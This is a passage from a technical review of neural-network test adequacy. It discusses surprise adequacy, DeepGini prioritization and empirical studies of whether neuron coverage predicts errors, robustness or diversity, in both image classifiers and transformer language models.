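$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x_i \in T} K\big(\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_i)\big), \qquad \mathrm{LSA}(x) = -\log \hat{f}(x).$$

$\alpha(x)$ is the trace of input $x$, and $T$ is the training set. A rarer trace has a lower density $\hat{f}$ and therefore a higher surprise score. With natural logarithms, each tenfold fall in density adds about 2.3 to the score. For classifiers, Kim and colleagues use only the training inputs that the network puts in the same class as $x$.

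Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) is a ratio of two distances:

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\|\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_a)\|}{\|\alpha(x_a) - \alpha(x_b)\|}.$$

The first distance runs from the new input to $x_a$, the nearest training input in the same predicted class. The second runs from $x_a$ to $x_b$, the nearest training input in any other class. DSA divides the first distance by the second, so distances of 2 and 4 give a score of 0.5. DSA needs classes, so it doesn't apply to a network that outputs a steering angle.

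Suppose the small network's training data consists of a, b and c. The hidden activations of d are 0.20 from those of a, its nearest neighbour in class A, and a is 0.22 from b, so the DSA of d is 0.89. The adversarial point (0.88, 0.18) is only 0.04 from a, but the network puts it in class B, so DSA compares it with b, which is 0.21 away. Its score is 0.93. An input can therefore be surprising even if its activations have barely moved, because they are unusual for its new class. But d scores nearly as high, and the network may well classify d correctly.

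### From surprise to coverage

To rate a whole test suite, Kim and colleagues divide the range from 0 to an upper bound $U$ into equal bins. Surprise coverage is the share of bins that contain at least one test's score. With $U = 2$ and four bins, tests with scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.2 fall in the first three bins, so coverage is 75%.

The upper bound is necessary because there is no limit to how surprising an input can be. A photograph of a traffic sign would have a very high surprise score for a network that classifies animals, but it would be a useless test. Kim and colleagues want a suite to include inputs ranging from familiar to very unusual. Each test falls into at most one bin, so covering all 1,000 bins in their experiments takes at least 1,000 tests.

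The 10,000 MNIST test images covered 46.0% of the DSA bins. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 72.3%, while neuron coverage rose only from 42.7% to 45.5%. Like the DeepGauge experiments, this one had no control group of additional ordinary images. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) later used DSA-based coverage to predict how many faults a test suite would detect, but this required fitting a separate model for each network. Predictions from LSA-based coverage weren't accurate.

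### Detecting adversarial inputs

Kim and colleagues first checked the scores on ordinary test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that accuracy was lower on the more surprising images in both datasets. They then trained a simple classifier to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones by their surprise scores. For each attack, they trained it on 1,000 images of each kind and tested it on the other 9,000 of each.

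The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. The reported AUC for DSA on all neurons was 97% to 99% on MNIST and 72% to 93% on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack.

The choice of layer can change these results completely. The table gives the AUC that Kim and colleagues obtained for CIFAR-10 when they calculated surprise from a single layer. BIM-B is one of two versions of BIM they tested.

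| Attack | LSA, first pooling layer | LSA, deepest layer | DSA, first pooling layer | DSA, deepest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 93.3% | 59.3% | 80.2% | 70.4% |
| BIM-B | 78.9% | 99.6% | 70.9% | 90.5% |
| JSMA | 82.6% | 73.3% | 79.0% | 90.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 73.5% | 62.2% | 82.0% | 94.5% |

With the deepest layer, LSA detected BIM-B images almost perfectly but FGSM images little better than guessing. On MNIST, its AUC for Carlini-Wagner images was above 99% in the three earlier layers but 38% in the last hidden layer, where the adversarial images were less surprising than the ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues found that DSA generally benefits from a deeper layer, but found no such rule for LSA. A tester who doesn't know which kind of unusual input to expect therefore has little basis for choosing a layer for LSA.

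These experiments test whether a detector can recognise altered images, not whether it can find the network's errors. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 18% of the ordinary test images, but a detector that flagged one of them would count as wrong.

### Retraining with surprising inputs

For retraining, Kim and colleagues drew 100 altered images at random from one of four ranges of surprise: the lowest quarter, half or three quarters of the scale, or the whole scale. They trained the network for five more epochs and measured its accuracy on all the altered images, repeating each experiment 20 times.

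Retraining on inputs from the whole surprise scale gave the best average result in 13 of 23 comparisons, but never on the driving network. Some of the wins were tiny, such as 92.56% against 92.55%. The paper highlights an MNIST network retrained on FGSM images chosen by DSA, which reached 15.60% accuracy with images from the lowest quarter of the scale and 27.69% with images from the whole scale. It reports this gain of 12 percentage points as a 77.5% improvement, which is the relative increase.

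The experiment also lacks a separate comparison with random selection. Drawing images at random from the whole scale is already close to that, since it excludes only images above the upper bound. The results suggest that a developer shouldn't retrain only on unsurprising images, but they don't show that calculating surprise is better than choosing images at random.

### The cost of comparing with the training data

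DSA compares each new trace with every relevant training trace, so its running time grows with the size of both the test set and the training set. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) timed the original program on 10,000 MNIST images. It took 4 minutes 44 seconds on a laptop, and their faster version took 13 seconds. They also found that using a random third of the training data reduced DSA's ability to detect adversarial images by less than 1%.

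Weiss and colleagues then trained the same MNIST architecture 100 times to see how much the scores depend on chance. The AUC of LSA for FGSM images ranged from 0.882 to 0.963 across the 100 networks. A developer who retrains a network with the same design and data could therefore find that LSA works noticeably better or worse.

The experiments also included images with realistic corruptions, such as changed contrast. The average AUC on these was 0.84 for DSA and 0.78 for LSA, compared with 0.97 and 0.92 on the adversarial images. Both scores still worked, but testing on adversarial images alone would have overstated how well the scores detect the kinds of change a camera might produce.

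### DeepGini

DeepGini ignores the hidden layers and uses only the probabilities that a classifier gives to its $N$ classes. The score for input $t$ is

$$\xi(t) = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{t,i}^2.$$

This is the Gini impurity, a measure that decision-tree algorithms also use. If someone drew two classes at random according to these probabilities, $\xi$ is the chance that they would differ. Probabilities of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) give

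$$1 - (0.9604 + 0.0001 + 0.0001) = 0.039,$$

and probabilities of (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) give

$$1 - (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.0625) = 0.655.$$

The highest possible score with three classes is 0.667, when all three are equally likely. DeepGini sorts the unlabelled inputs from highest score to lowest, and people label them in that order until the budget runs out. It needs no training data and no access to the network's internal values.

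### How quickly it found errors

A good ranking puts misclassified inputs near the front. The usual measure is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). For $n$ tests, $k$ of which the network misclassifies, with the $i$th of these at position $o_i$ in the ranking,

$$\mathrm{APFD} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} o_i}{kn} + \frac{1}{2n}.$$

If two of ten tests expose errors and are ranked first and third, APFD is $1 - 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85$. The best ranking would score 0.90, the worst 0.10, and a random order about 0.5. DeepGini's developers rescaled the results so that the best ranking scores 1 and the worst 0.

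They compared DeepGini with two ways of ranking tests by coverage. The first ranks tests by their individual coverage, highest first. The second repeatedly picks the test that adds the most coverage to those already chosen. The table gives results for the second method on the 10,000 MNIST test images with LeNet-5.

| Ranking | APFD | Time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 0.984 | 0.45 s |
| Surprise coverage, LSA | 0.658 | 9 s |
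| Surprise coverage, DSA | 0.658 | 1,177 s |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 0.639 | 9 s |
| k-multisection coverage, $k = 1{,}000$ | 0.599 | 34,045 s |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 0.384 | 4 s |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 0.023 | 11 s |

DeepGini placed almost all the errors near the front in under half a second, while multisection coverage took more than nine hours to produce a much worse ranking. Most of the coverage criteria did badly, partly because a small number of images reached the maximum coverage, which left no basis for ranking the rest. It took only 22 images to match the neuron coverage of the whole test set, and 86 to match its top-1 neuron coverage.

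The score of 0.023 for top-1 coverage is suspicious, however. Every test has the same top-1 coverage, so the criterion can't distinguish the 9,914 images left after the first 86. A random order should give about 0.5, but a score of 0.023 means that nearly all the errors came at the end. The program probably broke the ties in a non-random order, which may have affected the other coverage scores too.

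In another experiment, DeepGini's developers ranked adversarial images by DeepGini and by coverage criteria, then retrained eight networks with the first 10% of each ranking. Average accuracy on other adversarial images was 96% with the DeepGini ranking and 83% to 85% with the coverage rankings.

### Confident errors

Surprise and DeepGini's score both help a developer decide which inputs to label first, but neither can identify an error without a label. In the small network, a standard conversion of the output to probabilities gives point d a probability of 0.525 for class A and 0.475 for class B. The adversarial point has these probabilities reversed, so DeepGini gives both inputs a score of 0.499. DSA also gave them similar scores. If both belong to class A, the network has misclassified only one of them, and a person has to look at them to find out which.

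A network can also be confident and wrong. If it gives the wrong class a probability of 0.98, DeepGini scores the input at about 0.039 and puts it near the end of the queue, where a developer with a limited budget will never label it. *DeepGini* acknowledges that its assumption about uncertainty can fail and that the method doesn't find every error. Confident errors can be the most dangerous ones, because a system that defers to a human only when its confidence is low would miss them as well.

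Surprise can catch some of these errors if the input produces unusual activations, but it will miss an error that the network learned from its training data. If many training images of one kind have the wrong label, a new image of that kind will produce activations similar to those from training, and the network may be confident about it. Its surprise and uncertainty scores may then both be low.

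DeepGini easily finds most adversarial images. An attack that makes the smallest possible change stops when the wrong class scores just above the right one, which leaves the network uncertain. But raising $\kappa$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack gives the wrong class a larger margin, which could produce errors that DeepGini would rank low.

### Simpler scores work as well

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, repeated the DeepGini comparison with their own code, 38 other ranking methods and 100 training runs for each dataset. Because adversarial images favour DeepGini, they used realistic corruptions instead. They also added a text task, classifying IMDb film reviews as positive or negative.

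The simplest alternative they tried is 1 minus the highest class probability. They also tried entropy, a standard uncertainty measure that DeepGini's developers had considered but not tested. The table gives average APFD as a percentage. "Mixed" sets contain both ordinary and corrupted images.

| Ranking | MNIST | MNIST, mixed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, mixed | IMDb | Time on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
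| DeepGini | 98.2 | 87.8 | 70.9 | 68.9 | 73.5 | 1 s |
| 1 − highest probability | 98.2 | 88.1 | 70.8 | 68.8 | 73.5 | 1 s |
| Entropy | 98.2 | 87.3 | 71.0 | 69.0 | 73.5 | 1 s |
| DSA, most surprising first | 92.5 | 69.7 | 61.2 | 57.9 | 66.2 | 1,060 s |
| Neuron coverage, highest first | 38.6 | 45.0 | 48.6 | 46.5 | 26.5 | 11 s |

DeepGini again beat surprise and coverage on every dataset, but the two simpler scores did equally well. On IMDb, all three must give the same ranking, because with two classes each depends only on the higher probability. With more classes they can disagree. A score that uses only the highest probability rates (0.50, 0.50, 0) as more uncertain than (0.55, 0.225, 0.225), but DeepGini reverses the order, scoring them 0.50 and 0.60. The results suggest that these disagreements rarely matter in practice.

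Surprise did much better here than in the original comparison. On the ordinary MNIST images, ranking by DSA itself scored 92.5%, while ranking by surprise coverage scored about 65% in both studies. Surprise coverage increases as a suite includes more levels of surprise, so ranking by it also puts some very familiar images ahead of likely errors. A measure of a suite's variety can therefore be a poor way to choose which input to label next.

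Neuron coverage did worse than chance on IMDb, with an APFD of 26.5%. Reversing its ranking would raise the APFD to 73.5%, so putting the reviews that activated the fewest neurons first would have worked as well as DeepGini.

Weiss and Tonella also point out that DeepGini scored more than 98% with adversarial images in the original study but over 10 points less with corrupted ones in theirs. Some of that drop may come from the APFD scale, because they don't mention rescaling it, and without rescaling, no method can score above 90% on a network that misclassifies 20% of the tests. The scale doesn't affect the order of the methods within each column, since all of them ranked the same tests.

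The advantage was less clear when Weiss and Tonella used the rankings to choose data for retraining. DeepGini was usually better than the coverage and surprise methods from the original study on the image datasets, though sometimes only narrowly. On corrupted film reviews, DSA and another surprise score based on Mahalanobis distance were clearly better. The Mahalanobis score summarises the training traces by their mean and covariance, so it doesn't compare each new input with every training trace, and it ranked the MNIST images in 60 seconds. Surprise may have an advantage in retraining because the most useful inputs are those the training data represented poorly, whether or not the network gets them wrong.

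### Selecting tests for different purposes

Hu, Guo and colleagues, in *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, surveyed 90 papers on reducing the cost of labelling, 43 from software engineering and 32 from machine learning. They divided the work into four tasks: finding errors, choosing data for retraining, choosing the best of several models, and estimating a model's accuracy. The 46 papers on finding errors used 14 names for that task, including "test selection", "bug detection" and "failure prediction", so researchers in one field can easily overlook work in the other.

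Inputs selected to find errors can be useless for estimating accuracy, which requires a representative sample. Suppose a network classifies 95% of 10,000 images correctly, and a developer labels the 100 images with the highest DeepGini scores. If the network misclassified 60 of them, the selection has worked well for finding errors, since 100 random images would contain about five. But the network's accuracy on the selected images is only 40%, far below its 95% accuracy on the whole set.

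Hu and colleagues also criticise the common practice of scoring these methods by the share of all errors that the selected tests reveal. In the same example there are 500 errors, so a perfect choice of 100 images would reveal only 20% of them. The 60 errors that DeepGini found would count as 12%, which looks poor unless the reader knows the maximum was 20%.

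## Whether higher coverage means a better test suite

Saying that higher coverage makes a test suite better could mean that suites with higher coverage find more errors, that they contain more varied inputs, or that a search aiming for higher coverage generates better tests than one that doesn't. Each of these claims can be true without the others. For example, suites with higher coverage could contain more varied inputs without finding more errors. Coverage could also be correlated with the errors that existing suites find and still be a poor goal for a search, because the search may raise coverage without finding more errors.

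### Suite size and novelty

Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of its inputs, and a tester draws three suites at random:

| Tests | Errors found | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 40% |
| 500 | 25 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 62% |

Coverage and the number of errors found rise together only because both grow with the number of tests. The table therefore doesn't show that, of two suites of 500 tests, the one with higher coverage is better. An experiment has to compare suites of the same size to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of size.

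The DeepGauge experiments didn't control for suite size, since each set of adversarial images doubled the suite. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, compared suites of equal size on a CIFAR-10 network. A suite of 5,000 ordinary test images had a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial Carlini-Wagner images raised it to 63.83%, slightly less than the 64.50% reached by adding the other 5,000 ordinary test images instead.

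Altering an image can push neurons to unusual values whether or not the network then misclassifies it. Yuan and colleagues found that perturbations raised boundary coverage even when they left every answer unchanged. An experiment that compares adversarial images only with unaltered ones therefore can't show whether coverage responds to the error or to the alteration. It also needs similarly altered images that the network still classifies correctly.

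### Errors in suites of equal size

Chen and colleagues then tested seven criteria on nine combinations of dataset and network, including networks for steering and speech recognition. For each attack and each suite size (100, 500 and 1,000 inputs), they built 500 suites that mixed ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They checked whether the suites with higher coverage contained a larger share of adversarial inputs, or of inputs that the network got wrong.

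Higher coverage generally did not mean a better test suite for neuron coverage and four DeepGauge criteria, as most correlations were not even moderately positive. Strong neuron activation coverage did best of these five, but surprise coverage, which measures how many levels of difference from the training data a suite includes, did better. Its likelihood-based version had at least a moderate positive correlation on more than half of the nine combinations. Chen and colleagues conclude that comparing tests with the training data is more promising than counting neurons or sections, though they found surprise coverage unstable and its settings hard to choose.

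This design controls for suite size but not for novelty. If most of the adversarial inputs succeed, suites with more errors also contain more altered inputs, so surprise coverage may have detected the alterations rather than the errors. The result for the other five criteria is harder to dismiss, because they did poorly even though novelty could have helped them.

### Robustness across 100 networks

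Li, Ma and colleagues had already raised doubts in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). Dong, Liu and colleagues report in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that adversarial examples occur throughout the regions into which coverage criteria divide the space. A suite could then reach every region and still miss failures in all of them. The adversarial point near *a* in the small network is one such failure.

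Dong and colleagues examined the link between coverage and robustness on a much larger scale. They trained 25 networks, 14 on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10, and attacked each one with FGSM, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner. They then retrained each network separately on the adversarial examples from each attack, which gave them another 75 networks. The study took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

They measured robustness in two ways. The global Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, so a lower value is better. They calculated it by multiplying the limits for each layer. In the small network, these are 2 for the hidden layer and 12 for the output layer, which gives 24, above the true maximum of 20. The CLEVER score estimates how far an input must move before its predicted class can change, so a higher score is better.

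To compare these measures with coverage, Dong and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2},$$

where $n$ is the number of networks, $C$ is the number of pairs of networks that both measures put in the same order, and $D$ is the number that they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a value of −0.2 means that the measures agree on 40% of the pairs and disagree on 60%.

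Neuron coverage correlated negatively with the CLEVER scores (−0.16 to −0.29), so networks with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust. It had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. None of the other criteria correlated significantly with robustness on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, only strong neuron activation coverage had a positive correlation with robustness, which was weak, and three criteria had negative correlations.

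These correlations are little help in choosing a test suite, because they compare different networks that all ran the same original test images for a given dataset. A network with many neurons that rarely activate will have low coverage on any ordinary suite, whether or not it is robust.

Retraining experiments give more relevant evidence. Dong and colleagues compared how much each set of adversarial inputs increased the test set's coverage with how much robustness changed after retraining. They found no positive correlation for any criterion, and a negative one between top-k neuron coverage and the CLEVER scores on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, how well the retrained network preserved the original's correct answers predicted the gain in CLEVER score better than coverage did. The experiment used 42 retrained networks for MNIST and 33 for CIFAR-10, so it could have missed a weak benefit from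 coverage but should have shown a strong one.

### Retraining on tests that raise coverage

A suite can also prove its worth through the network that developers train on it. Shenao Yan and colleagues took this approach in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020). Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the procedure:

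1. Split the training images into several parts.
2. Alter the images in one part at random, using DeepHunter's image changes.
3. Keep each altered image that the original network misclassifies and that raises coverage.
4. Add these images to the training set, and retrain the original network on the enlarged set.
5. Repeat with the next part, without removing any images already added.

Each training set contains the one before it, so coverage can only stay the same or rise. If higher coverage produced better networks, the networks should have improved steadily. None of the quality measures moved steadily in one direction, either in the original study or in the replication by Yang and colleagues.

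That is a strict standard, because a measure that rose overall but dipped once would fail it. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because suite size grows along with it. The larger suites should have favoured the later networks, so the lack of steady improvement still counts as evidence against coverage.

Yang and colleagues added an experiment that tests much more directly whether coverage picks out the more useful failures. They retrained some networks on misclassified images that raised coverage and others on misclassified images that didn't. After each round, they updated the network and measured coverage on the latest version, as a developer would. If coverage does pick out the more useful failures, the first group of networks should be better.

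The two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 measures, which included the misclassification rate, the network's confidence in its wrong answers, and the share of wrong answers that remain wrong when the image is blurred (p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487). This doesn't prove that the two kinds of image are equally useful, since a larger experiment might find a difference. The measures also overlap, and several describe the adversarial images more than the network. But the comparison held most other things constant, and coverage brought no detectable benefit.

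Both teams also compared DeepHunter with gradient attacks. Shenao Yan and colleagues found that PGD exposed more failures, and Yang and colleagues confirmed this with PGD and FGSM on four image datasets, including satellite photographs (p < 0.001). This is limited evidence about coverage, because DeepHunter changes images at random while the attacks follow the gradient of the loss. The attacks would probably expose more failures whether or not DeepHunter used coverage to choose its seeds.

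The attacks and DeepHunter find different failures, however. Networks that Yang and colleagues retrained on gradient attacks became less accurate on DeepHunter's tests (p = 0.024), and retraining on DeepHunter's tests didn't fix the failures that the attacks had found. The problem remained when they restricted DeepHunter to changes of pixel values, such as brightness and noise, so its ability to rotate or blur images, which the gradient attacks lack, doesn't fully explain the difference. Similarly, in the *RobOT* study, networks retrained on FGSM and PGD did badly on inputs from coverage-guided tools. DeepHunter is therefore useful alongside an attack, but this may be due to its random image changes and not to coverage.

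### Raising coverage on purpose

The retraining experiments selected images that happened to raise coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues instead built coverage into the search for new images. They added a term to the Carlini-Wagner and PGD attacks that rewards a more even spread of activations. For Carlini-Wagner, the attack looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$c\,L(x+\delta, y) + \|\delta\|_\infty + \lambda \sum_{l} D\big(\mathrm{out}_l(x+\delta),\, U\big).$$

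The first two terms are those of the ordinary attack, and $L$ is low when the network gives a wrong answer. The new third term uses $D$, which measures how far the activations in each chosen layer $l$ are from the uniform distribution $U$, in which all neurons are equally active. Reducing this distance raises the activations of inactive neurons towards the average, which increases neuron coverage. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. At a threshold of 0.2, coverage rose by an average of 17% of its original value.

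They used this method on eight networks, six for classifying images and two for steering a car, and generated 2,095 suites of 100 images each. They then examined the correlation between neuron coverage and three properties of the suites:

- **Defect detection** is the share of altered images on which the attack succeeds. For the driving networks, they divided the steering angle into 25 intervals of 2° and treated these as classes.
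- **Naturalness** comes from two measures that researchers use to judge generated images. The Inception Score is high if an image classifier recognises a clear subject in each image and a variety of subjects in the whole set. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the features of the altered images with those of the originals, and a lower distance means more natural images. The study left out MNIST here, because both measures depend on a network trained on photographs.
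- **Output impartiality** measures whether the network's answers are spread evenly over the classes.

The measure of impartiality is Pielou's evenness, which comes from ecology:

$$J = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i \ln p_i}{\ln C},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of images that the network puts in class $i$, and $C$ is the number of classes. If the answers are spread equally over ten classes, $J$ is 1. If half of them fall in one class and half in another, $J$ is $\ln 2/\ln 10$, or 0.30. Each suite began with equal numbers of images from every class.

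Harel-Canada and colleagues calculated 64 correlations for each property and counted a correlation as strong from 0.7 upwards:

| Property | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Output impartiality | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

"Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?" concludes that higher neuron coverage leads to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and more biased predictions. According to the paper, the bias arises because some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search for higher coverage pushes images towards those classes.

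The evidence on defects supports the weaker conclusion that neuron coverage is an unreliable guide to them, not that it is consistently harmful. Most of the correlations with defect detection in the table were weak, and some were not statistically significant. Averaged over the networks, they were between −0.08 and 0.10 for seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold. The results also differed between similar networks. With the Carlini-Wagner attack and a threshold of 0.2, the correlation was 0.76 for a fully connected network with ten hidden layers and −0.23 for one with five. ResNet56 had moderate positive correlations with both attacks at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5.

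Pursuing coverage did make the attacks less successful. On average, they succeeded on 65% of the images with $\lambda$ at 0, 53% with $\lambda$ at 1, and 35% with $\lambda$ at 100,000. Some of this fall would probably occur with any additional goal, because the search has to balance more objectives. A comparison with an unrelated term of the same weight would have shown how much of the fall was specific to coverage.

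The naturalness scores are based on the Fréchet distance, which is calculated from 2,048 features, and a suite of 100 images is too small to estimate the joint distribution of those features well. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing suites of the same size than for judging how natural any one suite is.

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn about using neuron coverage as the objective when generating tests, though they don't claim it is useless. They compare their findings with those of Inozemtseva and Holmes, who had earlier found that code coverage in ordinary software wasn't strongly correlated with how well a test suite detects defects.

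### Other criteria and distinct faults

Neuron coverage is the crudest of the criteria, so better ones may succeed where it fails. Fuzzing experiments by Yuan and colleagues support this. On one network, fuzzing guided by their covariance-based measure, NLC, found more errors than random alteration did, while fuzzing guided by neuron coverage found fewer. Chen and colleagues' results for surprise coverage also support it.

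But both studies count failures, many of which may have the same cause. Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, therefore grouped similar failures and counted each group as one fault. They tested seven criteria, including neuron coverage, DeepGauge's measures and both kinds of surprise coverage, on six combinations of network and dataset with five suite sizes, which gave 210 configurations. Significant positive correlations between coverage and the number of faults were rare, and no criterion had them consistently across networks, datasets and sizes. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about five significant positive results in 210 tests.

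This does not necessarily contradict the favourable results for surprise coverage, because the two studies measured different things. A larger share of altered images in a suite can raise both surprise coverage and the share of errors without exposing a new kind of fault. Grouping failures also has a weakness, since images that look alike may fail for different reasons. Even so, the number of groups is more useful to a developer than the number of wrong answers.

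TEASMA, the method by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, makes coverage more practical to use by fitting a separate model for each network to predict fault detection. Suppose that 40% coverage goes with detecting 70% of the faults in one network and 30% in another. A general rule such as "reach 40%" would be useless, but a developer could still interpret the score using each network's model.

TEASMA worked with distance-based surprise coverage but not with the likelihood-based version, which Chen and colleagues found most promising. The best criterion evidently depends on how researchers define success.

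A good prediction also doesn't show that coverage itself matters. If the suites used to fit the model differ in size, the number of tests might predict fault detection nearly as well. Coverage is worth calculating only if it improves on a prediction from size alone. The fitted relationship may also no longer hold once developers generate tests to raise the score, because such tests can raise coverage in ways the original suites didn't.

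Doubts about coverage extend beyond the accuracy of image classifiers. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Trujillo and colleagues that found neuron coverage ineffective for testing deep reinforcement learning. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* cites another study that found only weak correlations between test adequacy and measures of fairness.

### Does coverage measure variety?

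Another reply is that coverage was never meant to count errors directly, and that a suite that exercises more of a network's behaviour may be worth having even if the network handles all of it correctly. DeepXplore's diversity experiment can't settle this, because it measured how far each image had moved from its seed.

The evidence from image networks is mixed. Lee and colleagues reported that methods with higher coverage found more distinct wrong labels. But when Yuan and colleagues compared real test images with noisy copies of only 100 of them, most of the older criteria gave the copies higher scores. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) uses a tool called DNNCov to compare several criteria and concludes that many of them are insensitive to both functional diversity and the ability to detect defects.

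The most favourable results come from language models. Ren and colleagues tested seven criteria on transformers, the type of network used in most current language models. They list six models in their set-up, but their main result tables include only three: BERT, with 110 million parameters (weights and biases), T5, with 220 million, and Llama-2, with 7 billion. The models performed four classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. T5 and Llama-2 also translated and summarised text.

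To apply the criteria to a transformer, testers must decide what counts as a neuron. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For Ren and colleagues, the neurons were the outputs of the attention units, which combine information from different tokens, and the outputs of the ordinary layers between those units. They averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in the text. This gives one value per neuron for texts of any length, but it can hide a neuron's strong response to a single word.

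The diversity test compared 5,000 real texts with two sets of slightly altered copies of a much smaller number of texts, one of 5,000 copies and one larger. Coverage should be highest for the real texts, then for the larger set of copies, then for the smaller set. The criteria produced this order in 26 of 33 configurations on the classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation. Most of the exceptions involved NLC, which can fall when a suite grows, or neuron coverage with a threshold so low that every set came close to 100%.

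They tested the balance of classes in a similar way. A suite of 5,000 texts from two classes should have higher coverage than 5,000 from one class, which should have higher coverage than 2,500 from that class. This order held in 30 of 33 configurations.

Part of each test checks only whether a criterion's score rises with the size of the suite. The larger set of copies comes from the same texts as the smaller one, and the 5,000 texts from one class differ from the 2,500 mainly in number. The comparisons between suites of equal size are therefore more informative, and they also favour coverage. In the classification results, the real texts scored higher than the equally large set of copies in 30 of 33 configurations and tied in the other three. The suite with two classes scored higher than the equally large suite with one class in 31 of 33 and tied in the other two.

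This is good evidence that coverage can detect large differences in variety. But few developers would choose thousands of near-copies or texts from a single class, so it is less clear whether coverage can distinguish between two reasonable test suites.

These results may differ from those Yuan and colleagues found with noisy images because of how the inputs were altered. Adding noise to an image changes many pixels and can push activations outside their normal range. Changing a word or a letter leaves most of the text intact, and averaging over the tokens further reduces the effect of the change.

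### Errors and noise in language models

Ren and colleagues also controlled for novelty, which most earlier experiments did not do. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered texts that it still classified correctly ("noise") or 5,000 that it misclassified ("errors"). The table shows how many percentage points each set added to coverage for four of the criteria. BERT is an encoder, Llama-2 a decoder, and T5 combines the two.

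| Criterion | Decoder: noise / errors | Encoder: noise / errors | Encoder-decoder: noise / errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| k-multisection coverage, $k = 100$ | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |

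Adding errors to a decoder's test suite raised strong neuron activation coverage, one of the two boundary measures, by 22.6 points, but harmless alterations raised it by 21.8 points. Without the harmless alterations as a control, an experiment using either boundary measure could wrongly suggest a strong response to errors.

Ren and colleagues put the additional coverage from errors at 0.32% over all the criteria. They also give 0.28% elsewhere in the text, and the 33 differences in their table average about 0.23 percentage points. The discrepancy matters little because all three figures are tiny compared with the rise from noise alone.

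However, 16 of the 26 comparisons for which the study gives a p-value were statistically significant, so the difference is not just chance. Causality-aware coverage, a newer criterion, measures the share of connections between neurons for which a statistical test can detect a causal effect in the suite's activations. It had significant differences for all three types of model. For decoders, errors raised it by 0.6 points and noise raised it by 0.1. Coverage responds to errors, but too weakly for a developer to infer from a rise in coverage that a suite has found any.

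### Coverage guidance in language models

A weak signal could still be useful in a fuzzer, which applies it thousands of times. Ren and colleagues started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 altered ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. They compared random alteration with searches that also kept and reused texts that raised coverage. The table gives the number of altered texts that changed the model's answer:

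| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three criteria | 2,045 |

Coverage guidance raised the share of adversarial texts from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more adversarial texts. This matches the figure in the paper's abstract, but the introduction gives 3.35%. The gain required all three criteria, and neuron coverage alone added only 0.15 points.

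Ren and colleagues measured the fall in BLEU, a score for how closely a model's output matches a reference text, on translation and summarisation. Random alteration reduced BLEU by 7.11%, guidance from any one of the three criteria reduced it by 7.56% to 7.94%, and guidance from all three reduced it by 10.65%.

Ren and colleagues say that combining the criteria produces a larger gain because they capture different aspects of the model's behaviour. That can't be true of the two boundary criteria, because any text that raises strong neuron activation coverage also raises neuron boundary coverage. Adding strong neuron activation coverage to the other two criteria therefore shouldn't change which texts the fuzzer keeps. The gain over boundary coverage alone, from 1,815 to 2,045, must then come from adding neuron coverage or from chance, and the table doesn't show how much the results vary between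 runs.

The comparison also has the same gap as the TensorFuzz experiments, because the unguided search appears to alter only the original texts, while the guided searches can alter a text several times. Altering a text repeatedly is more likely to change its meaning, in which case the new answer may be correct.

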